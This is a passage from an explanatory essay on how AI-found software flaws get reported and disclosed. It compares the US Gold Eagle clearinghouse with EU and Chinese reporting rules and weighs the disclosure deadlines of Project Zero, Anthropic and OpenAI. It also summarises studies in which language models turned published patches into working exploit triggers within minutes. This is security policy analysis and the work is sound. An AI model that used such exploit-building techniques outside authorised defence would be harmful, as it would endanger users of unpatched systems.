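The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House announced it twelve days late, on 14 July 2026, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) manage it.

Under the order, Gold Eagle should keep organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. These tasks address real problems, such as duplicate reports and overloaded maintainers.

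Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, which CISA also uses, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). In August, CISA added a separate channel for flaws found with AI. The channel's software confirms reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet the usual requirements become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A break-in that has already happened is a matter for the teams that handle incidents. A report from OpenAI on the Medicare intrusion it discovered, for example, would have been an incident report, even though an AI system found the way in.

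Finders have no duty to submit anything to Gold Eagle, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the programme coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. A volunteer project can therefore receive a Gold Eagle report that the US government has marked as urgent and have nobody free to write the patch.

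#### What protects a submitter

The order offers no protection to those who submit findings to the clearinghouse. This looks like a choice or an oversight rather than the drafters' usual practice, because the section on models requires confidentiality, safeguards against insiders and limits on use when a company gives the government early access. The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

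Protection has to come from an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares information about cyber threats as the Act requires gets some immunity from lawsuits, an exemption from antitrust law and a degree of confidentiality. This information includes security vulnerabilities, and federal agencies may use it only for listed purposes, mainly protecting systems and investigating certain crimes. Espionage isn't on the list, so the Act is a better safeguard against misuse than anything in the order.

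But the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised companies to check whether Congress had renewed it and whether it covered everything they planned to do, and if not, to seek protection through a contract with Gold Eagle. A large AI company can negotiate such a contract, but an independent researcher who subscribes to the same model probably can't.

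Another part of the order may discourage some reports. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally. A researcher who tested only a private copy of Pantry should have nothing to fear, but one whose AI agent accidentally entered a real household's site might hesitate to tell the government how it got there. A promise not to prosecute people who report in good faith would make such reports more likely, but the order doesn't include one.

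#### Results so far

When the White House announced Gold Eagle, it said the programme had already begun to receive and rank flaws. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed questions the announcement left open, including how long findings would stay among the participants before other users learned of them, and whether a software company that found a flaw through the programme could warn its own customers. A finder would normally want to know these embargo terms before sending anything.

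CISA's August notice answered some questions about how to submit a report. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts still considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Accounts published up to early September explain the programme's purpose but give no totals for flaws received, passed on or repaired. Counts like those Anthropic publishes would show whether Gold Eagle was reducing the backlog of reported flaws or creating another one.

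### The gravest findings

Gold Eagle suits flaws that somebody can patch. Companies seem to have relied on private conversations for findings too sensitive for a shared platform, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the cryptographic weaknesses they found. The NSA reportedly asked them to pause that research. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

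The White House has reportedly worked on a framework for disclosing sensitive AI findings, but no text appears to be public. Caputo and colleagues describe coordinated statements by the companies and the administration on 5 December, and consultation behind them, but mention no framework that either side was following. The disclosure framework is separate from the voluntary framework for early access to models that the June order called for. The early-access framework exists but was still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

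Private consultation between officials and companies is easier to adapt to unforeseen findings than a fixed rule, but it depends on personal connections. A small laboratory or foreign university that found the same weakness would not know which office to call, what officials might ask of it or whether it could refuse. A useful framework could be short: a named contact who answers at any hour, a deadline for the government's reply, a ban on offensive use of what the finder hands over, and a date on which the finder is free to speak.

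### Compulsory reports in Europe and China

The European Union and China both make some reports compulsory, and in both the main duty falls on the product's supplier. An AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's software therefore usually has a different legal position from the company that sells the software.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an *actively exploited* vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer sends all three through one platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

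"Actively exploited" means that there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of such exploitation, even if no patch exists. This deadline doesn't apply when a model merely finds a flaw in a sandbox, or when the finder tells the manufacturer about it. Anyone, including the finder, may report flaws voluntarily.

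In an open letter of October 2023, more than fifty security specialists warned that an earlier draft of the law would soon give dozens of government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws, which thieves would want and intelligence services might use. The final law lets the response team that first receives a report delay passing it to its counterparts on security grounds. That helps, but the list still exists. If each of 27 national teams had an independent 2% chance of leaking a particular report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^27, or about 42%. The 2% is invented, but the power to delay matters because the risk grows with each team that receives the report.

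China's rules, in force since September 2021, require the provider of a network product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The ministry therefore learns of flaws before the provider has had time to write a patch, when the flaws are most useful to an attacker.

The rules encourage finders to report flaws to the ministry but do not require it. They forbid disclosing an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider, and they normally forbid publishing it before a fix exists. A researcher in Shanghai could report a flaw in Pantry to its volunteers in Canada but not to CERT/CC in Pittsburgh.

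In practice the ministry has expected more of finders than the text suggests. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

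*Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reports to the ministry reach other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The paper shows that the agency has access to the reports, but not how often it uses that access. Even so, a foreign company has enough reason to assume that a flaw it shares with a Chinese provider will reach the Chinese state within two days.

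| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The manufacturer | The product's provider | Nobody |
| What starts the clock | Learning that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw | Learning of the flaw | Nothing |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | None |
| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry | CISA and the Treasury |
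| Position of an outside finder | May report voluntarily | Encouraged to report, with limits on telling foreigners | May report voluntarily |

A flaw in a product sold worldwide can fall under all three. If an American AI company finds a flaw in a product sold in China and the EU, its private report to the manufacturer can start the Chinese reporting period immediately, but the European one only if an attack follows. The company should know this before deciding whom to tell first, although withholding the report from the manufacturer would leave every user exposed.

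### Users in other countries

People outside the United States may object that they stay exposed for longer if an American company tells the US government first. The NSA might also want to spy on them, and in the case of EternalBlue it kept a software flaw secret for its own use.

When a bug can be patched, much of the disadvantage to foreign users comes from the finder telling a government before the manufacturer. Suppose a flaw affects a network device in 1,000 hospitals, 300 of them American, and the manufacturer needs 30 days to write a patch. If the finder tells the US government today and the manufacturer two weeks later, every hospital waits 44 days for the patch, though the American ones may get private advice in the meantime. If the finder tells both today, every hospital can have the patch after 30 days. The government still gets what it needs for defence, but loses the two weeks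 in which it alone could have exploited the flaw.

The American hospitals may still have a head start on temporary measures. The finder can reduce that lead by also telling national response teams in other countries, which often work together already. Inside Privacy (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026, the day after the Gold Eagle announcement, CISA, the NSA and their British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts published joint guidance on coordinated disclosure. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and response teams aren't always separate from intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

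The objection is stronger when nobody can write a quick patch, because early knowledge is then more useful and its advantage may last for months. Even so, people outside the United States also knew about the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the technical director of the British centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Cloudflare, which protects websites all over the world, was also briefed. Its chief executive urged the public to take the warning seriously but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could read the public advice and begin replacing its encryption, but it could not judge for itself how urgent the work was.

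A finder can tell every country at the same time which method is affected, which replacement is recommended and when to finish switching, but share the mathematics with only the few specialists who need to check it, including some outside the finder's own country. Sharing the mathematics with every government would be unsafe, since some would use the weakness against their own citizens or neighbours.

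## How long to keep an unfixed flaw secret

After reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it, the finder has to decide how long to wait before telling everyone else. Many finders set a *disclosure deadline* in advance, the date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines, mainly because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime.

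### What a deadline does

A deadline puts pressure on the vendor. Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade, according to an FAQ that Project Zero (2019) published and later updated. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Vendors did far better under the team's 90-day limit. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. This is better evidence than the anecdotes Culp and Schneier relied on, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline. Vendors may have become faster anyway, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from an unknown researcher.

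A deadline also limits how long users stay unwarned. Google (2010) gave this reason for an earlier 60-day limit for critical flaws. Someone who knows about a flaw can switch off the affected service or restrict access to it without waiting for a patch. According to The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running*, Japan's finance ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the foundation that runs Wikipedia took services offline in October 2026 as a precaution against two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites.

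But attackers read the same announcements. In the PHP case, some details got out early, people began using AI to search for the flaws, and the maintainers released the fix a day ahead of schedule. The danger is greater when no fix is nearly ready. In the spring of 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published exploit code for six unpatched flaws in Microsoft products without first sharing the details with the company, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*. CISA soon added three of them to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher*. This was an extreme case, because Microsoft had no time to prepare and attackers received working code.

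Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers. Its reports usually described one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a flaw of their own. AI has weakened this argument. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes from published patches for React, a popular tool for making websites. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's abilities in this field, describes a benchmark on which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed complete browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

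AI therefore makes secrecy less effective, but it also makes it more dangerous to publish a flaw before it is fixed. Whether disclosure deadlines should get shorter depends on which effect is larger and on how much faster vendors can fix flaws.

### Three policies

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November a policy of publishing a flaw's details a set number of days after Project Zero reports it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This replaced the *90+30 policy*, under which a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch, and one that was about to miss it could ask for a short grace period. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with the vendor over each one. Those negotiations sometimes took several exchanges just to agree on whether a flaw was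 fixed.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. The new limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the 90-day limit. A serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December can therefore stay secret until 31 March, but one it reports the next day can stay secret only until 31 January.

OpenAI does not commit to a strict disclosure timeline. It normally publishes with the vendor's consent, but its policy lists circumstances in which it may publish without consent. The policy dates from September 2025 and had not changed by July 2026.

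| | Anthropic | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days, fixed or not | No fixed limit |
| Later limits | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity and 45 for the rest | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | No fixed limit |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | May publish, with no set period |
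| Extra time | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw; longer in exceptional cases | No grace period, but rare exceptions | Case by case |
| Effect of severity | Changes the limit | None | No set rule |

Anthropic's new 30- and 45-day limits exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic has sent most of its reports without an outside firm's check, and if its own staff also didn't review many of those, the limits would leave out a large share of its reports. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to unreviewed findings.

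Anthropic has also been lenient about the old limit. It was still keeping some high- and critical-severity flaws secret more than 90 days after reporting them, and in November it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind, but a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequence has less reason to hurry for the next. Project Zero's rule is harsher and more predictable. OpenAI's rule puts the least pressure on vendors, because they can't tell whether they have two weeks or a year.

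### Whether severity should change the date

Silvanovich argues that attackers are as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one, even though the minor flaw can do less damage and a vendor may sensibly decide not to fix it. Project Zero also reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security, so it has few minor cases to treat differently.

If greater severity multiplies the harm from secrecy and the harm from early publication by the same factor, it doesn't change which option is better. Suppose one flaw could do ten times as much damage as another. Leaving users unwarned would be ten times as harmful if an attacker already had the flaw, but so would publishing it before a fix was ready.

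Anthropic gave no reason for setting two limits, but a plausible one is that an earlier date for serious flaws encourages maintainers to fix them first. Anthropic reports minor flaws too, and a maintainer with thirty reports needs to start with the worst. The disadvantage is that serious flaws get the least time, though they can need the most careful repair. A single date suits a finder that reports only serious flaws. Two dates seem better for one that sends long mixed lists, as long as somebody other than the overloaded maintainer can challenge the severity ratings.

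### The chance that someone else has the flaw

The independent finding of a flaw by someone else is called *rediscovery*. In a simple model it happens at a constant rate *r* per day, and the chance that at least one other person has found the flaw by day *t* is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.718. At an illustrative rate of 1% a day, the chance grows like this:

| Days since discovery | 7 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
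|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone else has the flaw | 7% | 26% | 36% | 45% | 59% |

The expected damage grows faster than these percentages. Suppose the flaw is in a program that runs on 10,000 websites, that whoever finds it next is an attacker, and that this attacker breaks into ten sites a day until the fix arrives. The expected number of break-ins over a wait of *t* days is

10 × [t − (1 − e^(−rt)) / r].

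The expected damage is about 307 if the fix takes 90 days and 41 if it takes 30. Cutting the wait by two-thirds cuts the damage by 87% because the attacker is less likely to find the flaw before the fix and has fewer days to use it. This calculation is the main argument for a short deadline, but it applies only if the deadline makes the vendor finish sooner.

Now suppose the deadline arrives and the fix is still 20 days away. If the finder publishes, more attackers join in and break into 30 sites a day. If the finder also describes a way to switch off the faulty feature, and nine in ten sites do so at once, the attackers manage only three a day. The expected break-ins over those 20 days are:

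| What the finder does | Deadline on day 30 | Deadline on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent until the fix | 66 | 126 |
| Publishes, and users can't protect themselves | 600 | 600 |
| Publishes, and nine in ten sites switch the feature off | 60 | 60 |

Publishing is far worse than waiting when users can't act on the news. When most users can protect themselves, publishing is clearly better on day 90 and about as good on day 30. These results depend on who else finds the flaw. If only one in five of them is an attacker and the rest keep quiet, silence leads to about 15 break-ins after day 30 or 36 after day 90, and waiting is better in every case in the table.

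Although the numbers are invented, comparing them shows that a finder who knows of a good stopgap has much better grounds for publishing than one who doesn't. The age of the flaw is a poor substitute for knowing whether a good stopgap exists. A finder might still publish when the grounds are weak, because other vendors will soon ignore a deadline that it never enforces. But this puts the users of one product at greater risk so that flaws in other products are fixed sooner.

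### How often people find the same flaw

Estimates of how often someone else rediscovers a secret flaw vary widely. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied a private collection of exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop's report on the study, other people had found about 5.7% of the flaws after a year and 40% after 14 years. At a constant rate, 5.7% a year would mean only a 1.4% chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo, so long secrecy would look fairly safe.

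*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that at least two parties had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The rate was higher for some products, such as Android, where it reached 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. This is about 0.25% a day, roughly fifteen times RAND's rate.

The two studies looked at different flaws. If someone has kept an exploit in a private collection for years, nobody has fixed the flaw it uses, and the owner may have chosen it because others were unlikely to find that flaw. Popular products such as Android attract many bug hunters, who may use similar methods. RAND also counted a rediscovery only if the second finder's discovery became public. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University quoted by The Intercept (2017), objected that this left out discoveries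 that criminals and foreign governments kept secret, which were the ones people worried about most. The true rate could therefore have been much higher than RAND's, although nobody could say by how much.

Neither set of figures fits a constant rate very well. At 5.7% a year, others should have found 56% of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but had found 40%. Android's rate should have reached about 26% by day 120 but was only a little above 21%. Some flaws are probably easy to find and attract a second finder within weeks, while the rest stay hidden for a long time. If so, much of the danger comes early, and even a 30-day deadline is too late to prevent it. (Another possible reason is that people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out.)

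AI could raise the rate of rediscovery by giving many people similar skill at finding flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested this by giving weaker models files with real vulnerabilities that AI systems had found, then checking whether they could identify the same flaws. Across all runs, the models rediscovered most of them, though no single run did. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one, and spreading the attempts across different models helped further because each missed different flaws. Telling the models which files to read made the task easier, but the results still suggest that rediscovery depends partly on how many people run a search, and that number is growing quickly.

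Records from actual bug reports point the same way, but none of them gives a usable rate:

- Google's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. The total number of reports has probably grown too, so the share of duplicates may have risen much less.
- VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, or 23%, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Some of these may be Anthropic's own findings counted twice, so the share doesn't show how often other people found the same flaws.
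- When Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for nothing, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder. An example this striking can't tell anyone what is typical.

In the spring of 2026, the researcher who found a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. A deadline of seven or 30 days would have made no difference in this case.

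Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as AI models improve, but its announcement gives no figure. It could publish one without revealing any flaw, by counting how many of its reports described a flaw that someone else also reported within 30, 60 or 90 days. Until someone does this, the rediscovery rate of 1% a day used in the model remains a guess, and a high one, since it would mean that someone else finds about 97% of flaws within a year. That may be about right for bugs that an ordinary AI scan finds. It is less likely for flaws that take special equipment or months of work to find, and the 2017 estimates may still be a reasonable guide to those.

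### Whether vendors can keep up

Google consulted the vendors that Project Zero reports flaws to most often. They objected mainly that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Silvanovich accepted this, so the limit does not fall to 30 days until 2028.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the flaws the team reported in 2026 and how long each took to resolve, and it shows how much vendors still need to improve. The counts below come from the 3 November list, and the count for each limit includes only reports old enough to have reached it. A report is resolved when the vendor has fixed the flaw or decided not to fix it.

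| Limit | Reports old enough to judge | Resolved within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84 | 18 (21%) |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 (43%) |
| 90 days | 46 | 37 (80%) |

Only about one report in five would have met the 2028 limit. Apple received 30 of the 84 reports, many about the same kind of image software, but excluding Apple raises the share only to 30%. However, all these vendors had a 90-day deadline and little reason to finish in 30 days, so the figures are a better measure of how quickly they usually fix flaws than of how quickly they could.

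The example of the 10,000 websites gives a rough idea of how much vendors must improve for a 30-day limit to work. Suppose vendors that meet the limit finish on day 30, the rest finish on day 50, and users can't protect themselves in between. The 30-day limit then does less harm than keeping the flaw secret for 90 days only if fewer than about 44% of vendors miss it. At their 2026 pace, 79% would miss it. On these assumptions, an immediate 30-day limit would have been reckless, and the case for a gradual one depends on vendors improving a great deal in about a year.

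Six flaws on the list were past their deadlines and still unfixed, and five of them were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of those had been open for 231 days, since 17 March.

The vendors also warned that a strict deadline could make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of worse ones reported by others. Project Zero had acknowledged in earlier answers that some vendors did this, and it hoped they would go back to judging flaws by their impact once more researchers set deadlines. If every report were due in 30 days, no finder would get priority by setting a deadline, but a vendor that couldn't fix everything in time would still have to choose, and it might choose the flaws whose publication would embarrass it most.

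A third worry was that vendors would stop trying if they saw no chance of meeting the deadline. Google's staged schedule is also meant to address this. It may work for a large company that can hire people and improve its testing before 2028, but the extra warning doesn't increase the hours that two volunteers can spend on a project they run.

Marcus Hutchins's warning about burnout came from the same worry. The list supports Silvanovich's reply that volunteer projects already fix her team's bugs in about 30 days. FreeType, a free library for displaying fonts, resolved each of four reports within four days. But handling four well-prepared reports in a week is different from handling the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in one email.

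Holt (2026), who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, explained that when a flaw is published without warning in the middle of a working day, a hobbyist maintainer can't start on it until the evening. He asked finders who publish anyway to at least have their AI write a possible patch. A deadline gives such a maintainer notice, but if a month of evenings isn't enough to fix the flaw, it still becomes public before there is a fix.

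Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It continues to supply patches and agree on a pace for reports, and it offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its AI. These measures should shorten the work on many ordinary bugs. They would be more convincing if the deadline for each report started only when the maintainer was ready for it under the agreed pace. Otherwise, a finder could send twenty reports at once and leave the maintainer the same 30 days to fix them all.

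Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys considered the vendors' objections fair but said the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. He is right that attackers won't wait for a vendor to get organized. But they may never find the flaw themselves, whereas publication ensures that they can learn of it. The finder has to weigh those risks, and a short extension will often be safer when a vendor is working hard and needs another week. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension in such cases, but Project Zero has stopped offering one to avoid negotiating with vendors.

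### Hardware, infrastructure and standards

Some flaws take longer to address than any of these limits allow. A chip maker can't rewrite a processor already inside a laptop, so it has to work with operating system makers on workarounds. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in widely used processors that could let one program read another's secrets, stayed under Project Zero's embargo for 216 days. Four flaws in Exynos modems, the chips that connect some phones to the mobile network, stayed secret for 136 to 174 days. These were among ten extensions in 2,103 cases, according to Project Zero. Silvanovich says the team will still make rare exceptions, but that hardware makers should prepare for sudden publication too, because an attacker may find the flaw first.

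Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. The operator of a water plant may have a patch within days but wait months for a chance to stop the machinery and install it. Anthropic also exempts flaws that require a change to a specification or to an RFC, one of the documents that define how the internet works. If the flaw is in the rules for how two computers start a connection, correcting one program could leave it unable to connect to the others. The people responsible for the standard have to agree on new rules, and every affected product then has to adopt them. Internet standards groups do much of their work in public, so even proposing the change can reveal the flaw.

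In all these cases, Anthropic promises to work out a timeline with the vendor but sets no upper limit. The lack of a limit is hard to avoid, but it partly restores the arrangement that Google abandoned because vendors took too long. An exception would be safer if the finder and vendor agreed on dates for the intermediate steps. For a chip flaw, they could set one date for a software workaround, another for warning users, and a third for an outside coordinator to review whether secrecy still helps. If the vendor missed the first date, the finder would learn of the delay after a month instead of a year.

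One compromise during a long embargo is to privately warn the operators of power stations and hospitals. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports this way because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary decisions about who gets included. For an ordinary bug, that is a good reason to keep the group small. But when a flaw will stay open for a year, it is hard to justify leaving a hospital without any advice, and the finder can often recommend a precaution without sharing the report.

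### Grounds for publishing without a fix

A missed deadline is only one reason to publish before a fix exists. The three policies between them allow several others:

- *Attacks have begun.* Anthropic and Project Zero then shorten the wait to seven days. OpenAI may publish once it has credible evidence of attacks.
- *The details are already out.* If others have published them, Silvanovich reserves the right to publish Project Zero's details as well.
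- *Nobody responds.* Anthropic tries a coordinator after 15 days and publishes when the normal period ends. OpenAI may publish if it thinks that contacting the vendor would be futile.
- *The vendor won't act.* Project Zero publishes a report once the vendor has said it won't issue a patch. OpenAI may do so if the vendor has not been diligent enough.
- *The vendor asks for it.* Project Zero publishes at the vendor's request, and OpenAI may publish with the vendor's permission.
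- *The law requires it, or publication is essential to protect someone.* Only OpenAI lists these grounds, and it counts its own property among the things worth protecting.

Evidence of attacks is the best of these reasons, because some attackers already know the flaw and users have the most to gain from a warning. It still doesn't justify publishing a working exploit, which would give the method to everybody else. Silence from the vendor is a weaker reason. The Medicare case showed that an important email can sit in the wrong inbox, so a finder should try a second route before concluding that the vendor won't respond. OpenAI's last ground is so broad that it could justify almost any publication, and the policy would be more useful to vendors if it explained how OpenAI weighs the danger to the product's users.

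A finder can also announce that a flaw exists but withhold the details. Willis (2025) described this as a way to help companies that build other people's code into their products and would otherwise hear of a fix late. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. It thought this information would be of little use to attackers, since all complex software has flaws. The information is more useful to an attacker who can set an AI to search the named product for a few hundred dollars, as people did with PHP once they knew roughly what to look for.

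Warning users before a fix is available has the same problem. If Pantry's volunteers stopped answering, the finder could tell households to switch off the sorting menu. This would protect private recipes on the sites that followed the advice, but attackers would also learn from the warning which menu to try on the other sites.

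## What to publish once a fix exists

Once Pantry's volunteers release version 4.3, attackers can work back from the fix to the flaw while many households still run version 4.2. The finder therefore has to decide how much to explain during this patch gap.

Users who are slow to install updates account for only part of the patch gap. Willis describes an earlier delay, the *upstream patch gap*, in which one company has finished a fix but the companies that use its code in their products haven't passed it on. For example, a phone's owner can't install a corrected graphics driver until the phone's maker includes it in an update. This delay is hard to measure. The Google Project Zero list of 3 November 2026 includes 57 resolved reports. For 11 of them, the fix reached the first user's device on the day the vendor completed it. For the other 46, the date the fix first reached a user's device is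 listed as unknown.

### Five levels of publication

A finder can publish a little or a lot, and each addition helps both sides.

| Level | Pantry example | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Pantry has a security flaw, and a fix is on the way" | Time to plan for an update | A program worth searching |
| Advisory | "Versions 4.0 to 4.2 can show private recipes to visitors. Update to 4.3 or switch off the sorting menu" | They learn whether the flaw affects them and what to do | The kind of flaw, and which versions to compare |
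| Technical explanation | "The function that builds the sorted list skips the privacy check" | Other developers can look for the same mistake, and administrators for signs of an attack | The cause, without the work of finding it |
| Proof of concept | A test site with one private recipe, and the click that reveals it | A way to test their own copy and check the fix | A working trigger to build on |
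| Full exploit | A script that copies the private recipes from every Pantry site | A realistic test of their alarms | A finished tool |

Most users need only the advisory. The technical explanation matters more to specialists, including anyone who has copied the faulty code into another program. Project Zero has long published explanations and proofs of concept after a fix. It says defenders ask for more information about their risks and use what it publishes to check that fixes work and decide which patches to install first. But AI can now do much of the work of turning a proof of concept into a real attack, so publishing one helps attackers more than it used to.

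Maintainers can also publish a proof of concept without meaning to. It is good practice to add an automatic test with each fix, so that the bug can't return unnoticed, but a test that triggers the old bug is close to a proof of concept. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined patches for 26,803 entries in the CVE catalogue and found that 70.2% contained no test files. Maintainers who do write a test could keep it private for a few weeks at little loss.

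### How fast attackers and users move

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tested how well AI can use a fix to trigger the flaw it repairs. They took 100 flaws in the Linux kernel that people had already shown to be exploitable. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the fix for each flaw and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before that fix, with no internet access, and asked it to trigger the flaw. It succeeded in 56 cases, taking 12 minutes and $2.49 on average. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64. The model did nearly as well on flaws that developers had fixed after its training data ended, so it was probably not just remembering published exploits.

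Success in this experiment meant crashing the kernel, and an attacker who wants control of the machine still has more to do. The model also triggered only 7 of the 24 flaws that depend on two events happening at almost the same moment. But models have improved considerably since then, so attackers would probably now succeed more often and in less time.

Nobody has comparably good figures for real attacks. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to work them out from public records. They collected 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, but only 590 (15.7%) also had a dated patch. They excluded 135 of these because the exploitation date fell on a day when a catalogue had added entries in bulk, and another 89 because they could not tell whether the patch or the exploitation came first. Among the remaining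 366 flaws, the patch came before the recorded exploitation in 307 cases, by a median of 188 days, and after it in 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

Users may have less than 188 days to patch, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. The data are also sensitive to errors in a single source. In an earlier version, one feed recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Older estimates also rely on uncertain dates. Researchers at Google's Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023, but warned that the date of a first attack is rarely public.

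The evidence on how slowly users patch is better, though much of it comes from companies that sell security services. Verizon's annual report on data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The data predate the surge in AI vulnerability research, so AI doesn't explain the decline, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out.

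Part of Verizon's evidence came from the security company Qualys, which analysed more than a billion anonymised records, counting each vulnerable copy of a program separately (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). In 2025, 35% of the copies were still vulnerable 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27%, and about 9% stayed vulnerable much longer. The 28 days are counted from the listing, not from the patch's release, and organisations that pay for a service like Qualys's probably patch faster than those that don't.

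Internet scans also cover systems whose owners pay nobody to monitor them. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a free program for running language models, and checked which had versions older than the fixes for five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the outdated addresses had upgraded by the second measurement. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of their owners may have upgraded at a new address. But for each flaw, at least 882 new addresses had appeared with a version that was already out of date. Waiting 30 days to publish makes little difference for systems like these.

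### Whether to wait 30 days

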